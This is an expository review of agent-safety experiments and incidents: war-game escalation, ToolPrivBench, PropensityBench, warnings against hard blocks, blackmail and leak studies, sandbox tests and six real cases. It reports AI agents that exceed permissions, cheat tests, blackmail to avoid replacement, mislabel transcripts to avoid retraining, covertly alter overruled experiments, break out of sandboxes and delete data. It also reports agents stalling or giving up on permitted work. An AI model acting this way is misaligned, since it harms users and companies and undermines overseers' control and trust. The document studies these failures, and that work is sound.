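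The four models with safety training used nuclear weapons in at most 0.21% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, used them in about 7%. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This is a clear example of a model treating possession as a reason for use, but it's a single remark from a model that nobody would deploy in this form.

Only nations with nuclear capability could launch a nuclear attack, so in principle one could check whether having the option made a nation more aggressive in other ways. The comparison would be rough, since the nations also differed in their histories and goals.

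All of those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. They had 30 options, described in words with no numbers to show which were more severe. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

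The models chose the escalatory options much more often. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some actions more severe than the player intended.

These results may not carry over to office work. Every game had a winner, the scenarios often described backing down as a disaster, and Payne had no human players for comparison. A model that refused to concede may just have been playing to win. The billing agent loses nothing by placing a hold on a disputed charge, so it has less reason to avoid the mild option.

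In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. The same actions were available in both, so access to the weapons can't explain the difference. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, someone who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 almost too passive.

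Prompts can also lead models to choose the milder actions on a menu more often. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 14-day simulation with Mistral 7B, keeping the same 27 actions but varying the prompt and the temperature.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
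| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to weigh objectives against adverse reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Both the lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt led to more conciliatory actions and cut violent ones by over 80%. Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Requiring the model to write down some peaceful strategies before acting seems to have mattered more.

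The temperature result fits the choice formula if the action Mistral favoured most in this calm scenario was rarely violent. An obstacle could reverse the benefit, as it did for the billing agent at temperature zero. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model with ten runs per condition. The nations still escalated by the end, though less, and the scores don't measure whether they achieved their goals.

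### Adding a way out

A player who makes concessions in a war game gives something up, whereas an agent usually loses very little by stopping or asking for help. Some models readily do so when given the option.

Zhong and colleagues gave their coding agents an added option to end the run by submitting a short message that flagged the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on normal tasks dropped only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated about half the time without the option, improved much less.

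The original instructions had already told the agents to stop if a test was wrong. But the software required a fixed number of turns and sent back each failed submission, so an agent had no real way to obey. Those repeated rejections are themselves an obstacle, and allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. For OpenAI's models, much of what looked like determination to cheat disappeared once they had an alternative to cheating.

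The new option came with an instruction to use it whenever the task contained an error, so one can't tell how much of the effect came from each. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They ran 12 models through 144 scenarios with simulated tools for banking, health records, door locks and similar systems. The users' requests were innocent but left out something important. One user asked the agent to give Alice Smith access to a home for a delivery, without enough detail to be sure which Alice Smith was meant.

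Some agents were told nothing about quitting. Others were told they could quit at any time, and a third group was told they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A language model then rated each run for safety on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, told it may quit | Safety, told when it must quit | Share of tasks quit in the last case |
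|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, mentioning the option to quit improved safety by 0.17 points on average, and explaining when to use it improved safety by 0.40. The gain from the explanation averaged 0.64 for commercial models but only about 0.15 for open-weight ones. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter instructions, so giving it a quit option would achieve nothing.

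Quitting in this experiment meant using the same "final answer" command that agents use to finish a task normally, so they gained little new ability. The main change was that they were told stopping was acceptable, which again suggests that how a company presents an option can matter as much as whether it exists.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points on average, even though agents abandoned up to 72% of their tasks. Most models started at around 1 out of 3, so they had little helpfulness to lose, though GPT-4o lost 0.31 points. A company whose agent already does its job well should expect a larger drop than the average, and would also need staff to handle the abandoned cases.

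An instruction to quit whenever the agent can't rule out harm is blunt because it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models decided almost optimally when to involve a human if they had time to reason and the prompt stated the costs of each choice. Further training on such decisions worked even better and carried over to new subjects and costs. The models were making simple yes-or-no predictions, however, and an agent halfway through a long task may find it harder to judge how serious its next mistake would be.

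None of these experiments both gave the agent a way to ask for help and removed the severe tool. A billing agent with a good way to refer cases might hardly ever use its delete tool, in which case removing the tool would add little. Or having the tool might make the agent slower to ask for help. Testing this would take four versions of the same agent: one with both the delete tool and someone to ask, one with only the tool, one with only someone to ask, and one with neither.

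## Experiments in which the permitted tools fail

If the billing agent's call to the ledger times out, the agent should usually retry. Yang and colleagues built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks, to see whether agents do this or switch to a more powerful tool. Every task includes less powerful tools that work, so the benchmark is a fair test of the selection claim.

### When trying again would have worked

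In each task, the agent has three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, any one of which can finish the job alone. The first call to each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools work every time. The agent gets five turns.

In one task, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, tried the ordinary enrolment tool and got an error message that ended "Please retry the request." It then called an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks, although it hadn't tried the other two ordinary tools.

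A run counts as over-privileged if the agent calls a powerful tool before it has tried all three mild ones. Language models wrote the tasks, so Yang and colleagues had two other models check that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then removed any task that a mild tool couldn't complete. They also screened out descriptions that made the powerful tools sound better. An agent therefore had little reason to think the mild tools were inadequate.

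Six of the eleven models in the original study chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of tasks. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran all 544 tasks on seven of those models and one new one.

| Model | Over-privileged, original | Over-privileged, rerun | Used a powerful tool at any point, rerun | Finished with mild tools only, rerun |
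|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Most of the original results held up reasonably well in the rerun. Llama was the exception. It often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. Its rate seems to depend heavily on the software around the model, so neither of its figures is very reliable.

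The fourth column, which shows how often each model used a powerful tool, is more important. Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18% of tasks but used a powerful tool in 87% of tasks. The official measure does not count the use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried each mild tool once, even though a second call to any mild tool would have worked. Four of the seven models used a powerful tool in more than 60% of tasks, though they never needed to.

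Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem and gave up too easily. In most tasks it tried each mild tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. It completed only 20% of tasks. Giving up is much better than deleting a customer's account, but a company wouldn't use an agent for long if it abandoned most of its tasks because of brief glitches.

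### How much the failures matter

The rerun also included a version in which nothing failed. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of tasks in that version and was over-privileged in 63.4% when the mild tools failed first, much like the smaller Qwen model described earlier. Llama's rate didn't change. Only the three smallest models were compared this way, so the best evidence for larger models is how their behaviour changed as errors accumulated.

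Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 of 544 runs (0.9%). It turned to a powerful tool after trying one mild tool in 13 runs, and after trying two in 35. If the other 539 runs all reached a second choice, it chose a powerful tool at that point in 2.4% of them, and at the third choice in 6.7% of the remaining 526.

These rates are rough because many runs must have ended early, when the agent retried a failed tool successfully or gave up. In the rerun, GPT-5.2 finished half of its tasks using only mild tools. If half the runs had ended before the third choice, the last rate would be about 13% instead of 6.7%. The runs that continued are also not a random sample, since an agent that retries tends to finish early.

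Part of the increase could arise because an agent that never repeats a failed call has one fewer mild tool to choose from after each error, but the same three powerful ones. Under the choice formula with fixed utilities, this alone would raise GPT-5.2's rate from 0.9% to 1.4% and then 2.7%. The actual increase was much steeper, so the errors probably also made the model favour the powerful tools more. Yang and colleagues think that agents lose confidence in the mild tools. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

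### Which powerful tools agents choose

The powerful tools in ToolPrivBench go further than the task requires in five different ways. The rates below are from the original study.

| What the powerful tool does | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses administrator rights | 83.5% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Skips checks or approvals | 87.1% | 45.7% | 29.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
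| Exposes more data than needed | 54.5% | 31.3% | 38.4% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Makes a permanent change where a temporary one would do | 49.5% | 27.5% | 29.7% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Affects more people or systems than needed | 37.4% | 13.1% | 22.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring severity as well as privilege. Models were generally least willing to affect more people than necessary, so the overall rates may exaggerate how readily they would cause widespread damage. Permanent changes, such as deleting an account, are more worrying because they were the most common type for GPT-5.2 and Claude, the two most careful models in the table. But Claude's 6.6% is only about six tasks.

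Differences between subjects were less consistent. Infrastructure tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that administrator commands look like a normal response to trouble in that work. GPT-5.2 was over-privileged in 17.7% of media tasks but only 3.1% of healthcare tasks, perhaps because its training made it more careful with medical matters. Qwen3-8B, however, was over-privileged in 64.6% of healthcare tasks. Averaged over all eight models in the rerun, rates ranged only from 24% to 32% across subjects, so a company can't count on its industry to keep an agent restrained.

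### Three attempts at a remedy

Teaching agents to refuse harmful requests didn't help much. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign training, which raised refusals on a standard test of harmful requests from 0% to 79.5% for one and from 21.6% to 85.8% for the other. The first model's over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because enrolling a student is a legitimate request, so the agent has to object to its own method of carrying it out.

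Yang and colleagues found that instructing agents to avoid powerful tools and to retry before switching helped, but the benefit shrank as failures accumulated.

In one task in the rerun, for example, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With no guidance, it got one error and switched to a powerful tool. When each tool's description labeled its privilege, it tried all three mild tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

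Labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the share of over-privileged runs fell by 12.9 percentage points, but the share that used a powerful tool after trying all the mild ones rose by 21.3. Combining labels with the instruction worked better, raising the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished with mild tools alone from 18.8% to 51.1%. The instruction's advice to retry probably explains much of the improvement, since labels don't include guidance on handling errors. With both, Kimi K2.5 still used a powerful tool in 57% of tasks.

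More guidance isn't always better. Claude finished 30% of tasks with mild tools when it had only the instruction, but 20% when it also had the labels. Irrelevant labels can also do harm. Labeling each tool with its typical response time raised DeepSeek's over-privileged rate from 18.6% to 30.7%, apparently in part because the model ended fewer runs without using any tools.

The third remedy was dedicated training. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on about 2,000 examples of good behaviour, then trained them further on new tasks, using the following rewards.

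| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishes the task with mild tools only | 1 |
| Tries every mild tool before any powerful one, but doesn't finish with mild tools | 0.3 |
| Stops earlier, without using a powerful tool | 0.1 |
| Uses a powerful tool before trying every mild one | −1 |

The training also included a small adjustment for long answers and wasted steps. After training, the over-privileged rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B (down from 64.9%) and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting. The models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

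This reward would be a poor choice for a billing agent with a delete tool. An agent that stops after one error and tells someone earns 0.1, while an agent that tries three mild tools once each and then deletes the account earns 0.3. That ordering may be acceptable if the powerful tool only skips a form, but when an action can't be undone, telling someone should earn more than taking the action.

The training tasks also used the same pattern of errors as the test, with every mild tool failing once and then working. The models may have learned that a second call always succeeds. Retrying is useful during an outage, but learning to retry wouldn't teach an agent what to do when the mild tools can't finish the job.

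### When only a forbidden tool works

In PropensityBench, by Sehwag and colleagues, the safe tool always fails and the instructions forbid the harmful one. The 979 scenarios involve cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. Each scenario runs with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses or threats to replace the agent.

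A run begins without pressure. The agent then receives up to twelve messages, each more urgent than the last, with later ones coming from more senior people. It gets up to twelve turns after each message. If it gives up, the next message arrives anyway. The run ends only when the agent first calls the harmful tool, which counts as a failure, or when the messages run out.

| Model | Used the harmful tool, no pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
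|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
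| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, at 79.0%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for judging current products.

One objection to this design is that the score partly measures how long the agent holds out against using the forbidden tool. No other tool can finish the task, so retrying can't succeed, and refusing doesn't end the run. GPT-4o correctly gave up on the task at 52% of the pressure levels it faced, and received another message each time.

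Sehwag and colleagues deliberately made the safe tool fail because they expected well-trained models to choose harm very rarely in calm conditions. They compare this to research on people, who mostly avoid harmful acts unless they are under severe stress or have strong incentives. A working safe tool would have let the agent finish without facing a hard choice. When the safe tool fails, the agent must either keep trying it or switch to a harmful one.

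That defence is reasonable if the question is whether a ban holds, because an agent that can't finish its task without breaking a ban should leave the task unfinished. The failures also came fairly early. In the runs that ended in harm, agents called the safe tool about three times and broke the ban, on average, between the second and third pressure messages. If the score measured only exhaustion, they would probably have held out longer. But the score doesn't estimate how often an agent would do harm in a job where it could wait an hour or ask a manager.

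The design makes it harder to say how much of the increase came from the pressure, because an agent in the full test has thirteen chances to fail, including the first stage without pressure. If GPT-4o's risk had stayed at 4.7% at every stage, it would have failed in 46.5% of runs, close to its actual score of 46.1%. By this calculation, only Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose by more than repetition could explain.

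Repetition probably explains less than that, since some scenarios are much more likely than others to produce a harmful call, and those would tend to produce one early. Over 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after one of the messages, which is also evidence that the messages mattered. But a polite reminder that the task was still open might have had a similar effect. A comparison group that received twelve neutral reminders would show whether it does.

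### What a tool's name can do

The effect of giving tools harmless names, already described for o4-mini, is easier to interpret than the effect of pressure, because the researchers changed almost nothing but the names. For example, they renamed a tool whose name began with "force privilege escalation" to "enable direct log access mode".

Some of the models that looked safest changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful tool use rose by 35 points and o3's by 30, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already using the harmful tool in most runs, rose by only 5. Real tools seldom have names that make a violation obvious, so the last column of the table may better predict how these models would treat a company's forbidden tools. The billing company could easily name its tool "permanently delete account" instead of "clean up account".

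ToolPrivBench deliberately used neutral wording for its powerful tools. Some of its models might have done better if the names had been blunter.

### Warnings and hard blocks

A company can also respond when an agent attempts something harmful. It can warn the agent and let the action go ahead, or it can use a hard block, a control that stops the action from running. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (February 2026) compared these responses, starting from a simple model of how an agent might decide to break a rule. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

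*U*(*a*) − λ × 1[*R*(*a*) > δ].

Here *U* is how well the action does the job, *R* is how serious a violation it is, and δ is the most risk a well-behaved agent would accept. The bracketed term equals 1 if the risk is above that threshold and 0 otherwise, so λ is a fixed penalty for crossing it.

Suppose a hold is worth 0.6 to the billing agent, a lock 0.8 and a deletion 1.0, and both locking and deleting cross the threshold. With a penalty of 0.5 for crossing it, the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, so the agent places a hold. If the hold then fails and its value drops to 0.2, the agent deletes the account. It never locks the account, because a lock carries the same penalty as deletion but is worth less. An agent like this would skip the intermediate options on any scale of severity.

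The paper doesn't estimate λ or δ. The fixed penalty is probably too simple, since the model in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment was less likely to pick a harmful answer when the harm was more severe. But the formula helps show why blocks and warnings might differ, because a block makes the harmful action useless while a warning doesn't change its value.

The experiment used 16 scenarios designed to provoke misconduct. In the standard version, the instructions told the agent to put one party's interests first, even if that meant bypassing restrictions. In one scenario, a security agent learned that its reward depended mainly on keeping a $1.2 billion contract, then discovered a data leak that it was supposed to report. Misconduct ranged from 22.4% of runs for GPT-5.1 to 98.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

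These rates are very weak evidence about ordinary work, because the agents were partly following instructions. Only one model was tested with a vaguer goal, and its misconduct rate fell from 70.3% to 44.2%. Differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves, and the researchers compared blocks and warnings twice.

| Response to harmful calls | Misconduct, main experiment | Misconduct, earlier experiment |
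|---|---|---|
| Refused | 64.1% | 79.7% |
| Severe warning, but the call ran | 70.3% | 90.8% |
| Minor warning, and the call ran | 98.7% | 93.5% |

Weaker responses led to more misconduct in both experiments, though the gap between refusals and minor warnings was 35 points in one and 14 in the other. Both experiments used only one model, Qwen3-235B. Other results were not consistent across the two set-ups. Lowering the stakes increased misconduct in the main experiment but reduced it in the earlier one, and telling the agent to maximise overall welfare also had opposite effects.

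The 64.1% is best read as a rate of attempts, and doesn't show that agents got past a hard block. A run ended as soon as the agent called the final harmful tool, before the environment could respond, so the environment could refuse only the preparatory steps. If a company blocked the final action, that tool would do no damage, but the company's logs might still contain many attempts.

A refusal can also lead an agent to try another harmful action. In one run, Qwen3-235B had three harmful tools and managed an investment fund whose losses were large enough to trigger a reset of the agent. It reclassified an asset to hide the loss, then tried to silence the monitoring system. When the system refused, the agent used the remaining tool to file false figures.

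Telling the agent that it would bear responsibility for its actions reduced misconduct in both experiments, to 57.6% in the main one. It also made the agent stall in a finance scenario where a customer needed an urgent transfer. Instead of approving or rejecting the transfer, the agent repeated the same harmless checks for an average of 13 turns. In one run, it explained that the transfer would now miss its deadline. A test that counted only harmful tool calls would have recorded this stalling as good behaviour.

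### Newer models and a locked file

None of the eight models in the ToolPrivBench rerun is from late 2026, and no one seems to have repeated PropensityBench on models that recent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) comes closest, with a smaller test of GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had another model simulate the user and the tools' output from there. This made the test hard to recognise. The agent had to edit a particular file that turned out to be read-only. In 87% to 94% of runs, depending on the model, the agent got around the protection, either by removing it or by making the change another way.

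A file can be read-only by mistake, and programmers fix such mistakes every day, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

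For two of the three models, then, the problem was mostly how they interpreted the obstacle, and one clear sentence fixed it. This result is more encouraging than PropensityBench's, where bans often failed, but these agents were under no pressure, they had at most three exchanges with the user, and the harm was much smaller. A lock that the agent can remove is also closer to a warning than to a hard block. In one run without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had set an extra protection on the file, removed it and never told the user.

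The same three models were more restrained when the workaround was more serious. In another test, the agent's own login stopped working and a colleague's login was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 runs out of 100. Some agents never came across it, so the rate among those that did is higher, but the gap between the two tests is large enough to suggest that these models don't treat every workaround alike.

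### The severe tool is always there

These experiments all give the agent the severe option in every run, so they test what it chooses after a failure but do not settle the tendency claim.

Researchers could also run ToolPrivBench without the powerful tools, as suggested earlier for the harmful tools in the toxic-proactivity scenarios. They could keep the same errors and count how often each agent retries, tries a different mild tool or gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be a good agent to test first, because it usually gave up after three errors and often mentioned the powerful tools when it did. If it retried more without those tools, their presence would be keeping it from finishing some tasks even in runs where it never used them.

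## Pre-release tests and incidents

An agent that forces through a course enrolment does little harm, but AI developers also test for acts that could ruin a person or a company. Since 2025, a few agents have done real damage outside simulations. The tests measure how often an agent does harm in situations designed to provoke it. Finding out how often such situations come up requires looking at incidents and usage data.

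### An agent with an email account

In 2025, Anthropic published a study by Aengus Lynch and others that tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company that could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval. The danger came from the contents of the inbox, which included proof of an executive's affair in one scenario and confidential blueprints that a rival wanted in another. Few companies would class email itself as a high-impact tool.

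The researchers varied two obstacles. In some versions, the company planned to replace the model later that day. In others, the company's new direction conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions, which was usually to serve American interests. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, both obstacles | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaks, conflict of goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
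| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

With neither obstacle, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. The agents could still read and send the same kind of mail, so the obstacles account for nearly all the harm. Email access alone had no measurable effect on acts this extreme. The study counted only blackmail and leaks, not how the agents handled the rest of their mail, so it doesn't refute the tendency claim.

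The researchers also deliberately ruled out milder options, using emails that implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. Blackmail was not an over-privileged choice by Yang and colleagues' definition, because no milder step would have stopped the replacement. The agent should have accepted its replacement, but the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had a decent alternative. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical routes when they had them.

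One other scenario did include a high-impact tool, the ability to cancel emergency alerts. It was meant for drills and false alarms, but the agent could use it while the executive was trapped in a server room that would soon kill him. The situation is far-fetched, as Anthropic admits, but it allows a rough check on whether models are less willing to take more severe actions. Under the same two obstacles, Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail in 79% of runs but cancelled the alert in only 22%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% for blackmail to 54% for cancelling the alert, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 79% to 94%.

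As in PropensityBench, prohibitions reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In another version, the researchers told Opus 4 to first work out whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were tests. Over all 500 runs, the rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what it did in the runs where it didn't say which it was. That is far below the earlier figures, so asking the question apparently made the model more careful.

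### The follow-up a year later

Anthropic has since reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models.

In one of their scenarios, the obstacle is a person's refusal. The model works as a research agent at an AI company, with broad permission to edit code and run jobs. It has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. The experiment is due to run that night. The agent can still decline to take part, but many agents instead blocked or altered the experiment without permission.

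Each of 12 models was run through the scenario 20 times. The agent intervened and told the team in 88 of the 240 runs, ranging from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. It intervened covertly in only 12 runs, 11 of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an agent pauses a job and says so, the project lead can restart it in the morning, but after a covert change the team may rely on an experiment that never really took place.

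The researchers searched many simulated workplaces for failures, then measured how often the failures they found happened again, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed agents do such things. They had adjusted this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may partly explain why Gemini did so badly. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model.

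Twenty runs is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 30% for Opus 4.7 and about 43% to 82% for Opus 4.6. Those two models clearly differed in this scenario, but there is too little data to rank most of the others.

In a second scenario, nothing blocks the agent, and the danger is that it will obey a harmful request. A company founder asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up records that would reveal a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. This served a better cause than tampering, but nobody can take back a warning once investors have read it, and the agent could simply have refused to help any further.

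Lynch and colleagues also tested how changing the available answers affected models' behavior. Models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. They could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the researchers warned them in the prompt that the developer would train future models out of anything labelled non-compliant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely answered "compliant" in 82.2% of calls and Claude Mythos Preview in 85.6%. When the researchers also allowed models to decline to label, those figures fell to 26.7% and 4.4%.

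However, giving the Claude models an easy way to avoid answering eliminated all of their correct labels as well as most of their wrong ones. A company that gives its agent a way to refer cases should expect it to refer some that it could have settled itself.

### What developers measure before release

A *sandbox* is an environment meant to keep an agent away from everything outside it. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The result also matters to ordinary users because the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model (Anthropic,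 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

If the sandbox was equally weak for all three models, the drop from 39% to about 3% reflects how they used their access. A developer can evidently improve an agent's behaviour greatly without removing any of its tools or access. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned that it might be in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict.

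Similar tests can give very different numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from two simulations it built after the real break-ins described below. One was a set of coding tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. The other was a cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets.

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Did something severely harmful in the exercise |
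|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures. Mythos 5.1 tried to leave in 0% of the exercises, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of them. Anthropic also reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, so the 0% doesn't mean the model never tries to get out.

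The rates in the last column are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary exercise, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Such tests can also miss a serious problem. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

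### Six real cases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Lynch and colleagues describe an agent built on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions for personal use. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a public software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

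The other four cases come from Anthropic's September assessment. In each, a Claude model had to break into a prepared machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Agent | Obstacle | Tools | Act | Milder option | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
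| Replit's coding agent | A freeze on changes | Commands that reached a live database | Deleted the database | Leave it alone and ask | A hard block during the freeze |
| OpenClaw agent | A maintainer's rejection | Submitting code, publishing online | Published a personal attack | Accept the decision or revise the code | Review before publication |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Sign-up checks on a public software repository | Running code, internet access | Published malicious software and entered a firm's database | Stay with the exercise's own machines | Isolation from the internet |
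| Internal Anthropic model | Its target shut down | The same | Broke into strangers' systems | Report that the target had gone | Isolation, an approved way to quit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1,800 actions without success | The same | Copied user data and deleted an account at a real company | Ask whether the company was in scope | Isolation, a stated scope |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had cut off its own target by mistake | The same | Entered an outside system and changed its settings | Quit | Isolation, a working quit command |

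The last two columns are based partly on hindsight. Still, every agent had a milder option. The early Opus 4.6 tried to take it by using a command for abandoning the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

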